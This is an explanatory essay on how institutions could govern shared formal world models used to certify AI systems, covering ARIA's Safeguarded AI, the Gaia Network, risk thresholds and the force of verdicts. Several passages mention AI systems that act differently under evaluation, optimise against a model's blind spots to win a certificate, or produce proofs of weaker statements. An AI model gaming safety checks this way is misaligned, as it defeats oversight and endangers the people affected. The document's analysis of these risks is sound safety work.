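# Institutional governance of shared formal world models for AI safety

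## What a shared formal world model is and why it needs governing

A formal world model is a mathematical description of how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, precise enough to prove things about. Some AI safety researchers want to allow an AI system to be deployed, or to take a given action, only after a proof that the chance of harm under the model stays below an agreed limit. A shared model is one that many developers and regulators rely on. It needs a steward, a body that maintains the model, decides which changes to accept and answers for its mistakes. Designing that body is mostly an institutional problem.

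The idea belongs to a family of approaches that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, named guaranteed safe AI. They argue that testing can reveal dangerous behaviour but cannot show what a system will do with inputs nobody tried. Their example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before release, but whose safety precautions users got around within a day. Relying on tests has since become harder to justify because some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report in *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). A proof, unlike a test, covers every case that the world model describes, including those nobody tried.

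Much of the AI industry uses "world model" differently, to mean a neural network that has learned from video or sensor data to predict what happens next. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, points out that such networks can predict well without containing the operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and safety constraints. Yu (2026) reviews the literature on their safety in *Towards Safe World Models* and similarly argues that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to act on. A model meant for proofs has to include its assumptions in a form that a reviewer can find and dispute.

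### Three parts and a gate

Dalrymple and colleagues build their framework from a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable and any limit on the probability of harm. The verifier is a program that checks whether a system meets the specification relative to the world model. A proof that passes the check becomes a certificate, which holds for one system, one specification and one version of the model.

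Their appendix gives the definitions in symbols:

- A policy π is the AI system seen from outside, a rule that turns the history of observations and actions into probabilities for the next action.
- The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next.
- The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, for instance the probability that somebody comes to harm within a year.
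- The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range.

The world model may return a set of distributions, called a credal set, because the evidence often doesn't show which one is correct. If one group of experts puts a failure rate at 1% and another at 5%, the model can keep both figures instead of averaging them, and a cautious specification will require the limit to hold under each. Sets also help with human behaviour, which nobody can model both accurately and legibly. The model lists a range of things people might do, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them.

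*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) turned the framework into a workflow. It set out a research programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, which says it backed the programme with £59m. In the workflow, AI assistants propose changes to the models and specifications. A version control system stores the changes, and humans audit each one. Other AI systems search for a proof that, for every plausible starting condition, the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a set percentage. If a proof checker accepts the proof, the final step is to deploy the proven system.

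That last rule is the gate. It can be applied once, before deployment, or before each action, with a backup controller that takes over when no certificate arrives in time. Dalrymple also wanted a "sociotechnical gate", in which groups of stakeholders deliberate about acceptable risk and make the final go/no-go decision. Even in the original design, then, a valid proof was required for release but did not guarantee it.

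The arrangement requires little trust in the AI systems that do the work. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. A system nobody understands can therefore search for the proof without anyone having to trust it. People still have to trust the specification and the world model. Dalrymple calls the models a "root of trust" for certification and says teams of humans must audit them. He does not say who appoints the teams or what happens when two of them disagree.

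### How a proof inherits the mistakes of its model

*Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, in Tom's Hardware, describes how a team at Google DeepMind recently had AI agents verify the compiled code that does the encryption for Signal, the messaging application. The agents first defined how the processor's instructions, registers and memory work and how a Linux process runs. They then wrote 5.3 million lines of proof in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, to show that the code behaves as specified. They flagged about 1% of the codebase for humans to review. Older projects of this kind took experts years. As proofs become easier to produce, at least for software, the reliability of their conclusions depends mostly on the definitions they start from. If one of those definitions described an instruction wrongly, every line of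 the proof could be correct and the conclusion about the real chip could still be false.

The same gap appears wherever a machine enforces a rule. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes a check that lets an AI agent take a high-stakes action only after independent parties confirm the action's preconditions. The paper acknowledges that the check guarantees faithful enforcement of a stated policy, but that the policy may still be wrong. It compares this to a physician who follows every procedure to write a prescription for an illegitimate purpose.

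Dalrymple and colleagues quantify the gap in a footnote. If a system is proved safe for n steps relative to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then the real system stays safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error of 1 in 10,000 per step and 1,000 steps, that probability is at least about 90%. To support a risk limit of one in a million over the same 1,000 steps, the error per step could be no more than about one in a billion. The bound is pessimistic, since many modelling errors do no damage, but it shows how easily uncertainty about the model can far exceed the risk calculated in the proof.

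Suppose an AI system will run a pump in an industrial plant. The pump fails with probability 10⁻⁴ per year of operation. A failure harms someone only if the alarm sensor is down at that moment, because otherwise staff hear the alarm and step in. The safety specification caps the probability of harm at 10⁻⁶ per year.

The yearly risk depends on how often the sensor is down when the pump fails. If the sensor fails independently of the pump, it might be down in 0.1% of pump failures in the model. The yearly risk is then 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the limit, and the system passes. But the pump and sensor may share a power supply, or one flood might reach both. If a shared cause disables the sensor in 10% of pump failures, the yearly risk is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵, which is ten times the limit, so the system does not pass.

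| What the world model assumes | Sensor down, as a share of pump failures | Risk of harm per year | Result at a limit of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sensor fails independently | 0.1% | 10⁻⁷ | Passes |
| A shared cause can disable both | 10% | 10⁻⁵ | Fails |
| Both possibilities stay in a credal set | 0.1% to 10% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵ | Fails if the limit must hold throughout |

Both calculations are valid proofs whose arithmetic a verifier would accept, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either. The assumption about the sensor determines whether the plant may switch the system on, and the crossover lies at 1%. Engineers know this problem well. Dalrymple and colleagues use redundant components to show how a safety argument can multiply two small failure rates into a tiny one, provided the failures are independent.

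Data would take a very long time to settle the matter, because a pump that fails once in 10,000 years gives almost no failures to learn from. If the sensor were down in 10% of pump failures, an observer would need about 29 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing this even once. That means about 290,000 years of pump operation, or 290 years for a fleet of a thousand pumps. In practice somebody traces the wiring, looks at comparable plants and makes a judgement. Insisting on keeping both possibilities, as in the last row of the table, is also a judgement, because it in effect refuses the permit.

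So the person who enters that figure has some of the power to approve the system. In a private model the figure would affect only one plant, but in a shared model certificates at every site with that kind of pump could depend on the same component (a part of the model that people can write and replace separately). A mistake would affect all of those sites, and correcting it might undo approvals on which operators had already spent money.

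There are still good reasons to share a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall once developers can reuse existing specifications and methods, and they hope that rival parties could check each other's certificates with little mutual trust. They also argue that explicit assumptions make democratic oversight easier, because a regulator or an outsider can challenge them. This is sound, but a challenge also needs a process for receiving it and somebody with the authority to change the assumption. People disagree about whether that calls for one official model, several competing ones or only a common toolkit.

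### Where the proposal stands

Nobody maintains a shared formal world model on which permission to deploy AI systems depends, and the programme that came closest to planning for one has changed course.

In 2024, Dalrymple hoped for a worldwide scientific consensus that developers should use the most advanced AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. His argument was partly game-theoretic. If the route to safe use of very powerful AI took less than about 15 years, and earned more than about 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn in that time, then under some plausible assumptions the major players could agree to follow it and none would gain by defecting. In that future, the programme's software would be the platform for a "global assurance mechanism" that countries and companies could use to verify certificates from each other's AI systems.

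The first change came in November 2025, when ARIA stopped a selection process just before choosing a team for a large machine-learning effort to train AI systems specially for the workflow. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the capabilities he had meant to fund would probably arrive anyway. He thought it more likely than not that the selection would have produced no winner. The programme would instead broaden its toolkit for modelling and verification, and his leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure.

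By May 2026 the programme had a new director and a rewritten thesis. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, version 2.0, reports that the £18m earmarked for machine learning has gone to the toolkit. She also gives up, for now, on the political half of the original plan, because timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme will instead concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Funding runs to the end of 2027, and she lists how to steward the open-source tools after that, including their maintenance, standards and governance, among the unsolved questions.

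This is a retreat from the gate as a worldwide rule, and it makes a mandatory international model less likely than it looked in 2024. A steward is still needed, because Ammann still wants organisations to be able to rely on each other's certificates, for example when a regulator accepts a vendor's safety case or one team builds on a component that another has verified. She observes that as proof search scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Anyone who reuses such a component also takes on its assumptions, with or without a treaty.

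Governments rely on instruments other than a shared world model. In Britain, the AI Security Institute tests new models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, as The Indian Express reported in *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its access is limited. In September, the institute said that no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The government also supports a new AI Assurance Consortium. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the consortium's first-year mandate covers a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a map of the information that auditors need from clients. These are early steps towards a profession of AI auditors, and the mandate does not include a shared world model.

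### What other regulated models can show

No shared formal world model has a steward to study, so the closest evidence comes from fields where a regulator already relies on a model. The proposals already refer to such fields. ARIA spoke of guarantees like those the public expects of nuclear power and passenger aviation, and Dalrymple and colleagues point to industries in which a developer must state every assumption behind a risk figure and the regulator may reject it.

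Such cases can show how people behave when money or permission depends on a model's output, including whether reviewers stay independent of the firms they review and what happens to an approval when the underlying model changes. Writing the model in a formal language will not change committees, budgets and conflicts of interest much. The cases are not evidence that a proof gate would keep an AI system safe, and three differences weaken the comparison even for institutional design.

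One reason a shared model needs governing is that a proof magnifies errors in its assumptions. An engineer who reads that a pump carries a risk of 10⁻⁷ can doubt the figure, add a margin or call someone who has seen the wiring, but a verifier does none of this. In the pump example, an error in a single parameter turns a refusal into a permit. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent model could certify every system put to it. Operators may also fail to question a mathematical certificate, because it looks highly authoritative. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) warns of automation bias, the documented tendency of operators to lean on authoritative predictions even when they are flawed.

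A capable AI system may also search for the model's errors. Firms in every regulated industry look for weaknesses in the rules, but an AI system could do so far more thoroughly. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem for specifications as Goodhart's law, under which a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a strong optimiser targets the measure. The same can happen with world models. Suppose developers train the plant's AI system until it earns a certificate, under a model in which pump and sensor fail independently. The system might put both on one power circuit because that is efficient. The model does not penalise that choice, so the system would still earn its certificate even though the real risk had risen a hundredfold. This could happen without malice if the system's search were thorough enough to find what the model leaves out.

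Software verification already has a mild version of this problem. *AXLE* (2026), which describes a set of tools for checking Lean proofs, explains that AI-written files can compile without errors and yet fail to prove the intended statement, for instance because they prove a weaker one. The remedy is to compare the proof with a separate file that states what was to be proved, which works because somebody has already written down the right statement. A world model would have to be checked against the world itself, and no one has a correct description of that to use as a reference. The proposals include monitoring after deployment for observations that contradict the model. This helps with errors that show up before they do harm, but the shared power circuit might not show up until both devices fail.

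Finally, the proposed scope is far wider than a single hazard. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines the world model as covering all potential future effects relevant to the specification. Ammann lists possible applications from cryptographic software and medical devices to epidemics, climate and the macroeconomy. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that because AI systems do much of their damage through people, a model used to veto harmful outputs must also forecast the human social world, which would be harder than modelling physics.

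Dalrymple and colleagues give several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. A model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. An AI system that could reliably carry out elaborate plans would show that the relevant parts of the world are predictable. And every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. The last answer is the strongest, but it supports writing assumptions down without showing that anyone can write down enough of them. The 2024 thesis was more cautious in practice, seeking early applications where scientists already had a solid shared understanding and the difficulty was mainly the number of components.

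Experience from other regulated models therefore applies most directly to single components of that sort. A steward could borrow a good deal from existing practice for a component about pumps, but much less for one about how a population reacts to an AI system's advice.

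## Choosing between one model, many models and a common toolkit

Models of pumps and of public opinion could be components of one world model, or separate institutions could maintain them as unconnected models. This choice determines how many stewards there are and what each is responsible for. Dalrymple originally proposed a single comprehensive model, built by an international coalition. The Gaia Network would let rival models of the same subject compete for users. ARIA's programme now builds only a common language and tools, and leaves experts in each field to write their own models.

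### One comprehensive model

Dalrymple described the single model in December 2022 under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. Beyond certifying products, he wanted a coalition to use the model to train and verify one very capable AI system. That system would help end the "acute risk period", roughly the years in which a badly controlled AI could cause a catastrophe.

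Human representatives would first agree on what is open to negotiation. As in the later ARIA workflow, AI services would draft the world model and people would review it. Other AI services would help stakeholders express their wishes in the model's formal language. A training process would then search for policies that do well under various weightings of those wishes, and a solver would pick a compromise among the stakeholders. Finally, the stakeholders would vote on whether to deploy it, by weighted majority or by some other rule that such a majority prefers.

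Calling this "one model" is slightly misleading, because it is formally a credal set, which contains a large class of models. The software that stores it would also record who has reviewed each piece, where reviewers defer to one another and where they "agree to disagree". Two groups of experts could therefore each keep their own figures, but they would share a set of editorial rules and a single decision at the end.

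The design depends on what Dalrymple calls the Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis, which holds that a model can be accurate enough about the processes that matter while a group of people still fully understands it, in the sense in which people understand existing science. No individual would have to understand all of it. He thought the hypothesis plausible, and expected that if it or another of his assumptions were wrong, this would become clear before deployment, making the attempt "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is reassuring only if the coalition is willing to declare failure after years of work, which may be difficult because the members voting on deployment would have paid for the model.

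A timetable from 2023 divided the project into four stages. Academic proofs of concept would come first, followed by projects inside AI companies before the end of 2023. By 2028, the leading laboratories would formally agree to invest more together, and by 2029 an international consortium would start building the full system.

In work published in 2023 for the AI Objectives Institute, which works on public input into AI, Turan, Collins, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more modest route. They would start with decisions that involve no advanced AI, such as how to share out research grants or run an electricity grid. One of their examples is participatory budgeting, in which residents decide how to spend public money. The formal part of this example is short. Given a finite list of proposals and a budget, an option is any way of assigning non-negative sums to the proposals that add up to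 no more than the budget. A language model would translate a plain description of the decision into constraints of this kind.

Predicting the consequences of each option is harder. The roadmap's first "world model" is a council of experts who write down what they think would happen under a given policy, with the help of simulations where these exist. In later versions, experts would also give probabilities, for instance by being offered a bet whose odds are adjusted until they are indifferent, and a language model would turn their answers into parameters of a formal template. Setting up the institution before the formal model seems sensible, because a city could find out within a few budget rounds whether its experts forecast well, without anyone getting hurt. But the city would learn little about how the council would cope with a capable AI system that is searching for the council's mistakes.

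Turan and colleagues acknowledge that formalising and verifying everything might slow AI development. They would welcome the delay as extra time for safety work if every major laboratory committed to the architecture. Without such commitments, some laboratories might find the burden too heavy and take a riskier path.

### Rival models that users choose between

Rafael Kaufmann and his collaborators proposed the Gaia Network in December 2023 as a more practical way to reach the same goal. He calls it a "world-wide web of causal models". Anyone could publish a model of some part of the world, several models of the same part could coexist, and users would choose the ones that predict best for them.

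Kaufmann explains the protocol using the example of a plant geneticist testing a new strain of maize. Her statistical model contains some quantities she is studying, such as the gain in yield, and others she has to assume. She links each quantity to an entry in a shared dictionary, so that her "yield improvement" means the same as everybody else's. When she runs the model, the network finds the published studies of that quantity and combines them into a pooled distribution, whose mean and spread are roughly weighted averages of the means and spreads in the studies. Her model starts from this distribution and updates it with her field data. She then publishes her result without sharing her raw data. The result joins the pool and shifts the estimates in other people's models, including larger ones such as a forecast of food security.

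Contributors earn credit according to how much they narrow the gap between a model's inferences and the available information, as measured by each model that receives the contribution. Statisticians call this gap free energy. A foundation could award prizes based on these measurements, and Kaufmann hopes the prizes will eventually lead to a market in knowledge. Farms and food companies would join because better forecasts earn them money. For AI safety, decision-making programs would query the relevant models before a risky action, simulate its effects and estimate the probability of harm.

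This is also the core of his case against a central project. He argues that a "monolithic, centralized and comprehensive gatekeeper" would be very slow and enormously expensive to build from scratch, whereas a network that people already use for crops and supply chains would provide safety as a "fringe benefit", without needing political will or dedicated safety funding. The designers add that models in daily use are tested against reality sooner than models in a central archive, so people find their errors sooner. The point about incentives is a good one, because maintaining a model is dull work and people who need its forecasts for their own business have a reason to keep doing it.

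The network does not yet operate at scale. In 2023 its designers built a prototype for farmland and tried it with a conservation group in Colombia. The prototype passed estimates between local models, but the designers had not fully built or tested the trust models and the economics, both of which a safety gate would depend on heavily.

### Whether users would choose well

In Gaia, each user decides how much weight to give each study, so there is no official answer to any question. Kaufmann accepts that the pooled figure can differ "depending on which node you ask". A user might weight studies by how useful others have found them, by who vouches for whom, or by checking the authors' credentials, code and data. Kaufmann expects users to converge as evidence about quality accumulates.

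That freedom is harmless in many settings, but in the example of the pump and its alarm sensor it could decide whether the plant gets a permit. Suppose that one study finds the sensor down in 0.1% of pump failures, another finds 10%, and the plant passes if the pooled figure is no higher than 1%. If w is the weight on the pessimistic study, the pooled figure is 0.1% × (1 − w) + 10% × w, which reaches 1% when w is 1/11, or about 9.1%. An operator who gives the pessimistic study 9% of the weight therefore gets the permit and one who gives it 10% does not, although neither has falsified anything.

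Competition on predictive success would correct this slowly, and at first it might make things worse. Suppose the pessimistic study is right. The sensor still works in nine pump failures out of ten, and each time it does, the optimistic model scores a little better, because it gave that outcome a probability of 99.9% and the pessimistic model gave it 90%. There is a 35% chance that the first ten pump failures include no double failure, in which case the record would favour the wrong model by almost 3 to 1. A fleet of a thousand pumps would take about a century to produce those ten failures. The first double failure, which is the accident the gate exists to prevent, would swing the score by a factor of 100 in favour of the right model.

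User choice works best when outcomes arrive often and the person choosing suffers the consequences of a mistake. A farmer who relies on an overly optimistic model of soybean yields loses part of his own harvest, usually within the year. But when a plant operator relies on an overly optimistic model of the alarm, he gets permission to run the plant, and people near the pump face most of the risk. AI developers would often be in the operator's position. They could also ask an AI system to search the network for the most permissive weighting that still looks defensible.

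The designers' argument that the network resists contamination does not address this problem. They reason that old contributions stay on record, so users can revisit them, compare models and mark down the bad ones. This may help against noise and fraud when users want the truth, but it helps much less when a user wants a permit and can choose among honest studies.

The obvious remedy is to take the choice away from the party that benefits. A regulator could fix the weights, or require a system to pass under every model that meets a minimum standard. Gaia's designers allow for something similar, which they compare to a financial regulator telling banks to change how they model risk. But a steward would then have to decide which models meet the standard. The network could still supply the steward with evidence, since it would make it easy to see that two studies of the alarm disagree by a factor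 of 100.

### A common toolkit for separate models

ARIA's programme was narrower than the Open Agency Architecture from the start. In its original thesis, ARIA described a gatekeeper that keeps an AI agent within agreed limits "for a given application", and promised a demonstration in at least one narrow domain. Dalrymple's April 2025 call for proposals likewise described open-source tools that domain experts would use to write and refine models of their own fields.

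Ammann explains that the tools should not impose one way of modelling because engineers and scientists already use many specialised languages, including differential equations, Markov processes and circuit diagrams. Picking one as the standard would exclude some applications too early. The programme therefore aims for a common mathematical foundation in which people can express and combine all of them. ARIA expects its theorists to deliver a single, dissertation-length definition of the resulting languages. Ammann compares the ambition to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL, which many programs use to query databases. A hospital and an airline can both use SQL for unrelated records without agreeing on what belongs in a database.

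That kind of agreement is much easier to reach than agreement about the world. It also lets pump specialists write the model of pumps.

However, separate models can leave gaps between them. Suppose a water company's model covers the pump and the sensor, and a grid operator's model covers the substations. The shared power supply lies on the boundary, and each body may reasonably assume that the other's model covers it. In the example, that connection made a hundredfold difference to the risk. A consortium with a single model could also miss it, but someone there would be responsible for looking for it.

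A toolkit isn't neutral either, because whoever defines its language makes some decisions for every field. If the language could hold only single probabilities, every domain body would have to pick one figure for the sensor instead of keeping both possibilities in a credal set. Ammann's foundation is meant to accommodate both ordinary probabilities and the deeper uncertainty that credal sets represent, so the programme has avoided that particular mistake. An error in the proof checker would likewise affect every certificate that relied on it.

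The people who make tools and the people who make models also overlap. HASH, a software firm, leads the programme's work on how people and AI systems write formal models together, and is also developing applications for pharmaceutical supply chains with firms in that industry. This helps the builders learn what users need, but a future steward could not assume that the toolkit's developers have no stake in how particular models turn out.

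### What happens when two models disagree

The designs differ most when two models give opposite verdicts on the same system.

| | One comprehensive model | Gaia Network | Common toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Everything relevant to safety, including links between fields | Whatever somebody has a reason to model | Fields with a willing maintainer, with possible gaps between them |
| Cost | Very high, and mostly before any benefit arrives | Spread among users who want forecasts anyway | One shared bill for the tools, plus a bill for each model |
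| Who answers for a wrong assumption | The coalition | The model's author, or the user who relied on it | The body in charge of that field, or the toolkit's maintainer if the language or checker is at fault |
| Opposite verdicts | Both possibilities stay in the credal set, and the members vote | Each user follows their own weighting | Each body decides for its own field, and overlaps need a separate rule |

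Suppose the water company's model treats the pump and the alarm as independent, so the system passes. The grid operator's model puts both on one cable, so the system fails. A comprehensive model would include both versions in its credal set, and the system would fail a strict specification. This is cautious, but it also means that any group able to get its own version into the set could block a deployment, so the rules for admitting versions would matter a great deal.

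On Gaia, the operator could run the plant on the basis of the favourable weighting, while a neighbour who consulted the same network learned that the plant was unsafe. Both would be using the system as its designers intend. The neighbour would have no obvious body to complain to, because the researcher who wrote the optimistic study never approved the plant and the operator only relied on published work.

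A common toolkit would make it easier to find the cause of the disagreement. If both models use the same language, software can trace the opposite verdicts to one assumption about a cable, which an inspector can then check. The bodies would still have to agree beforehand on which model prevails until the inspection, because the toolkit does not settle that. They might give each body the final decision on its own components, or apply the stricter verdict.

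For a safety gate, separate domain models built on a common toolkit seem to be the best starting point, provided that somebody is explicitly responsible for the connections between them. A comprehensive model handles those connections better in principle, but it requires worldwide agreement before it has proved useful anywhere, and the same coalition would write the assumptions and vote on the result. Gaia's methods for pooling evidence could serve either arrangement, as long as permit applicants don't choose the weights.

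### Objections and replies

Critics of the comprehensive model have mostly doubted that anyone could build it. Dalrymple agreed that it would be among the most significant scientific projects in history, but believed that it would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. One sceptic doubted that a good enough simulation could be that easy, or that the method could prove even one robot factory safe. Another asked whether a formal model of an ordinary computer would have to include every undiscovered security flaw. A model that treated every unfamiliar action as possibly unsafe would not need to list those flaws, but it would also rule out much useful work.

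These doubts were hard to answer without small demonstrations. Supporters had suggested simple tests, including a version of Super Mario in which an AI system would have to cope with a credal set of possible worlds. About two years later, one of those supporters could find no public example, and said this was the main reason he hesitated to recommend such plans to policymakers. Someone should have built a toy version by then unless it was hard to do, in which case the difficulty was worth knowing about.

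Gaia met similar objections. A reader of Kaufmann's article protested that, before dangerous AI arrives, scientists would have to change how they plan, fund and publish research, and businesses would have to adopt a complicated system for their own decisions. The reader also asked why AI companies would submit to the network. One of the designers conceded that the chance of overall success was low, but argued that the Open Agency Architecture was more demanding still, because it would fail unless AI could automate at least 99% of the technical work. He answered that the companies might be persuaded or coerced, and that every AI safety plan faces the same collective action problem. The reader remained unconvinced that such a network would emerge "by default" and thought that a working minimal version would be the best reply.

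The amount of expert labour was a strong objection in 2023, when AI systems could do little of it. It is weaker now that AI agents can write millions of lines of proof about real encryption software, though the Signal proof is little evidence of whether they can write good models of the physical and social world. The objection about coordination has become stronger. The four-stage plan needed a joint commitment from the laboratories, and ARIA's programme has since stopped relying on international consensus. The designer's answer about collective action is true but incomplete, because some plans need less of it than others. A regulator could require certificates for water pumps in one country without waiting for anyone else, and a toolkit would be useful to that regulator even if no AI company signed up.

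### The organisation ARIA planned

For a while ARIA also planned to create an institution with some of a steward's duties. It set aside £18m for a single new organisation to develop the programme's machine learning, including AI systems to help experts write world models. ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* called for a diverse board with the "key mission" of ensuring that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity and society at large. The April 2025 call under Dalrymple made this the board's "sole mission".

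ARIA was this strict because the technology could do harm in the wrong hands. The organisation had to be a British non-profit with excellent security. ARIA excluded for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it did not expect them to meet its governance and security standards. An AI company could still set up an affiliated non-profit and share its brand, funding or licences, so long as the two had separate boards and legal structures. Applicants also needed promises of at least £3.6m from other funders.

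ARIA left the constitution to the applicants, and admitted that it did not know what the most robust one would look like. It asked them how they would choose and replace board members, whether they could make non-profit status close to permanent, and what would stop the technology from passing to a successor company with other aims. Dalrymple's June 2025 call allowed applicants up to 40 pages for questions about the organisation and up to 10 for the technical plan. A separate group of researchers was to test the organisation's procedures for deciding whether to release anything.

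The June call also put this organisation in charge of maintaining part of the toolkit. The teams building the software and its interfaces were to finish in August or September 2027 and then hand over their code. This would have given the code a maintainer, but the combination would have been awkward. The toolkit is open-source and depends on outside scrutiny, while ARIA expected much of the new organisation's own research to stay private and most of its patentable inventions to become trade secrets.

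A handful of teams received funding from a £1m budget to spend three and a half months on full proposals, but none received the £18m. According to ARIA's account of the cancellation, Dalrymple told two colleagues about his doubts over the selection. One of them, the agency's chief technology officer, asked whether they could stop it immediately. Dalrymple quickly agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision on a call. Such speed is admirable in a research funder, but developers and regulators who rely on certificates would need a steward that is harder to shut down.

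Progress in general-purpose AI was a reason to drop the machine-learning team, but someone still had to maintain the toolkit. The competition did not test any of the proposed constitutions, because no board ever took office.

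## Deciding how much authority the model has over deployment

ARIA planned to give one board a mission that covered developing, deploying and releasing the technology. A steward would need to divide responsibilities more precisely. Its constitution has to specify whether a proof is enough to authorise deployment, counts in the applicant's favour, or is one of several documents to consider. It also has to specify who makes the human decisions before and after the proof.

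### Five powers behind one permit

The permit for the pump involves five decisions. The first is what the facts are, including how often the sensor is down when the pump fails. The second is what the specification counts as harm, which might be any injury to staff, or might also include a polluted river. The third is the acceptable risk, here 10⁻⁶ per year, which appears in the specification but can be set by a different body. The fourth is whether to grant the permit after checking the certificate. The fifth, if anyone has the power to make it, is whether to override that verdict, either by stopping a plant that has a valid certificate or by letting a plant run without one.

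One body could hold all five powers and decide quickly and cheaply, but it could also use one power in place of another without anyone noticing. Suppose the body believes that the sensor is down in 10% of pump failures but also thinks the plant is worth having. The calculated risk is 10⁻⁵, ten times the limit. The body could raise the limit to 10⁻⁵, which would be public and controversial, or it could enter 1% for the sensor, which lowers the calculated risk to the existing limit of 10⁻⁶. The plant gets its permit either way, but the second method makes a decision about acceptable risk look like a finding about the sensor.

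Caution can accumulate in the same way. If the modellers choose 10% because it is safer, and the people who set the limit divide it by ten to allow for uncertainty in the model, the applicant is penalised twice for the same uncertainty. Separate bodies can make this mistake too, but they have to hand the figure over in writing, which gives someone a chance to ask what margin it already includes.

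Other combinations cause different problems. A body that writes both the specification and the facts may define harm as only what its model handles well, leaving out pollution if the river is hard to model. A body that has issued 500 permits has a reason to resist new evidence about the sensor, since accepting it would mean admitting that the permits were wrong. If the body that issues the verdict can also change the limit after seeing an application, applicants will negotiate over the limit instead of making the pump safer.

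Overrides that stop a certified system need different rules from those that allow an uncertified one, because a mistaken stop costs money while a mistaken approval can kill people. It makes sense to let several bodies stop a system but only one allow an exception, with published reasons and an expiry date. Under Dalrymple's sociotechnical gate, stakeholders could only stop a system. If exceptions become routine, the gate is advisory in practice, even if it is legally binding.

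Software can enforce some of this separation. In *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, each party that confirms a precondition for an AI agent's action signs its statement with its own key. The hub that decides whether to allow the action cannot forge another party's signature, and it refuses the action if a statement is missing or has expired. However, a valid signature proves only who made a statement, not that the statement is true. The organisation must also decide beforehand which actions are risky enough to need these checks. That choice can matter more than the hub's decision, because an action that nobody classified as high-risk never reaches the hub.

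Facts and values don't separate cleanly. Whether to keep the 10% figure when only one study supports it depends partly on how bad a mistake would be. No division of labour will remove this difficulty, but it can assign the judgement to the right body. The modellers can report the whole range and explain the evidence for each end, and the body responsible for acceptable risk can then decide whether the limit must hold across that range.

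### Setting the acceptable risk in public

ARIA's programme treated that last responsibility as a matter for the public. In an October 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple offered £3.4m to between two and six teams from economics, law and the social sciences, for up to 18 months. He wanted tools that representative groups could use to deliberate about safety specifications and "acceptable risk thresholds" for a given application. He also asked for bargaining methods for groups whose goals and risk tolerance cannot be reconciled, and decision procedures that an organisation could adopt through its bylaws.

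The call's tools include the societal risk curve, which regulators use in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation. It plots the frequency F of accidents that kill at least N people against N. A society can draw a line on this chart and refuse any system whose curve rises above it. The line reflects how much worse people consider one large disaster than many small accidents, which a single limit such as 10⁻⁶ does not.

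The slope of the line can decide whether a system passes. Suppose system A kills one person about once in 1,000 years and system B kills 1,000 people about once in a million years, so both cause an average of 0.001 deaths per year. If the line is F = 10⁻²/N, it permits a frequency of 10⁻⁵ at 1,000 deaths, and both systems pass. If the line is F = 10⁻²/N², it permits only 10⁻⁸ at 1,000 deaths, so A still passes but B exceeds the limit by a factor of 100. The choice of exponent reflects an attitude towards catastrophe, and experts on pumps or software have no special authority over it.

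After deliberation of this kind, someone would still have to divide the accepted risk among individual systems. The public can more easily say what risk it accepts from a whole industry than from one machine, but a certificate covers one system. If people accept one fatal accident in 10,000 years from a fleet of 1,000 plants, an equal split leaves each plant with 10⁻⁷ per year. The pump meets that limit exactly under the optimistic assumption about its sensor and exceeds it by a factor of 100 under the pessimistic one. Someone would have to divide the total again when a 1,001st plant applied. An equal split would also favour operators who can make their plants safe cheaply over those whose product is more useful.

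The call funded research into these methods and outlined who should decide on a threshold. However, it gave no body the power to set one.

### Advisory, presumptive and binding force

A model's verdict can have three degrees of legal force. The regulator must consider an advisory verdict but may decide otherwise. A presumptive verdict settles the matter unless somebody shows that the model is wrong for the case at hand. A binding verdict leaves the regulator no discretion, and anyone who disagrees must get the model, the limit or the law changed.

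| Force | After a pass | After a fail | If the model does not cover the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The regulator may still refuse | The regulator may still approve | The regulator decides on other evidence |
| Presumptive | Approval, unless an objector rebuts the model | Refusal, unless the applicant justifies a better one | The applicant must justify another method |
| Binding | Approval | Refusal | A default rule decides |

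A pass and a fail need not be equally binding. Under Dalrymple's gate, for instance, only a fail is binding. This is sensible for dangerous systems, because the errors a proof inherits from its model matter mostly when the system passes.

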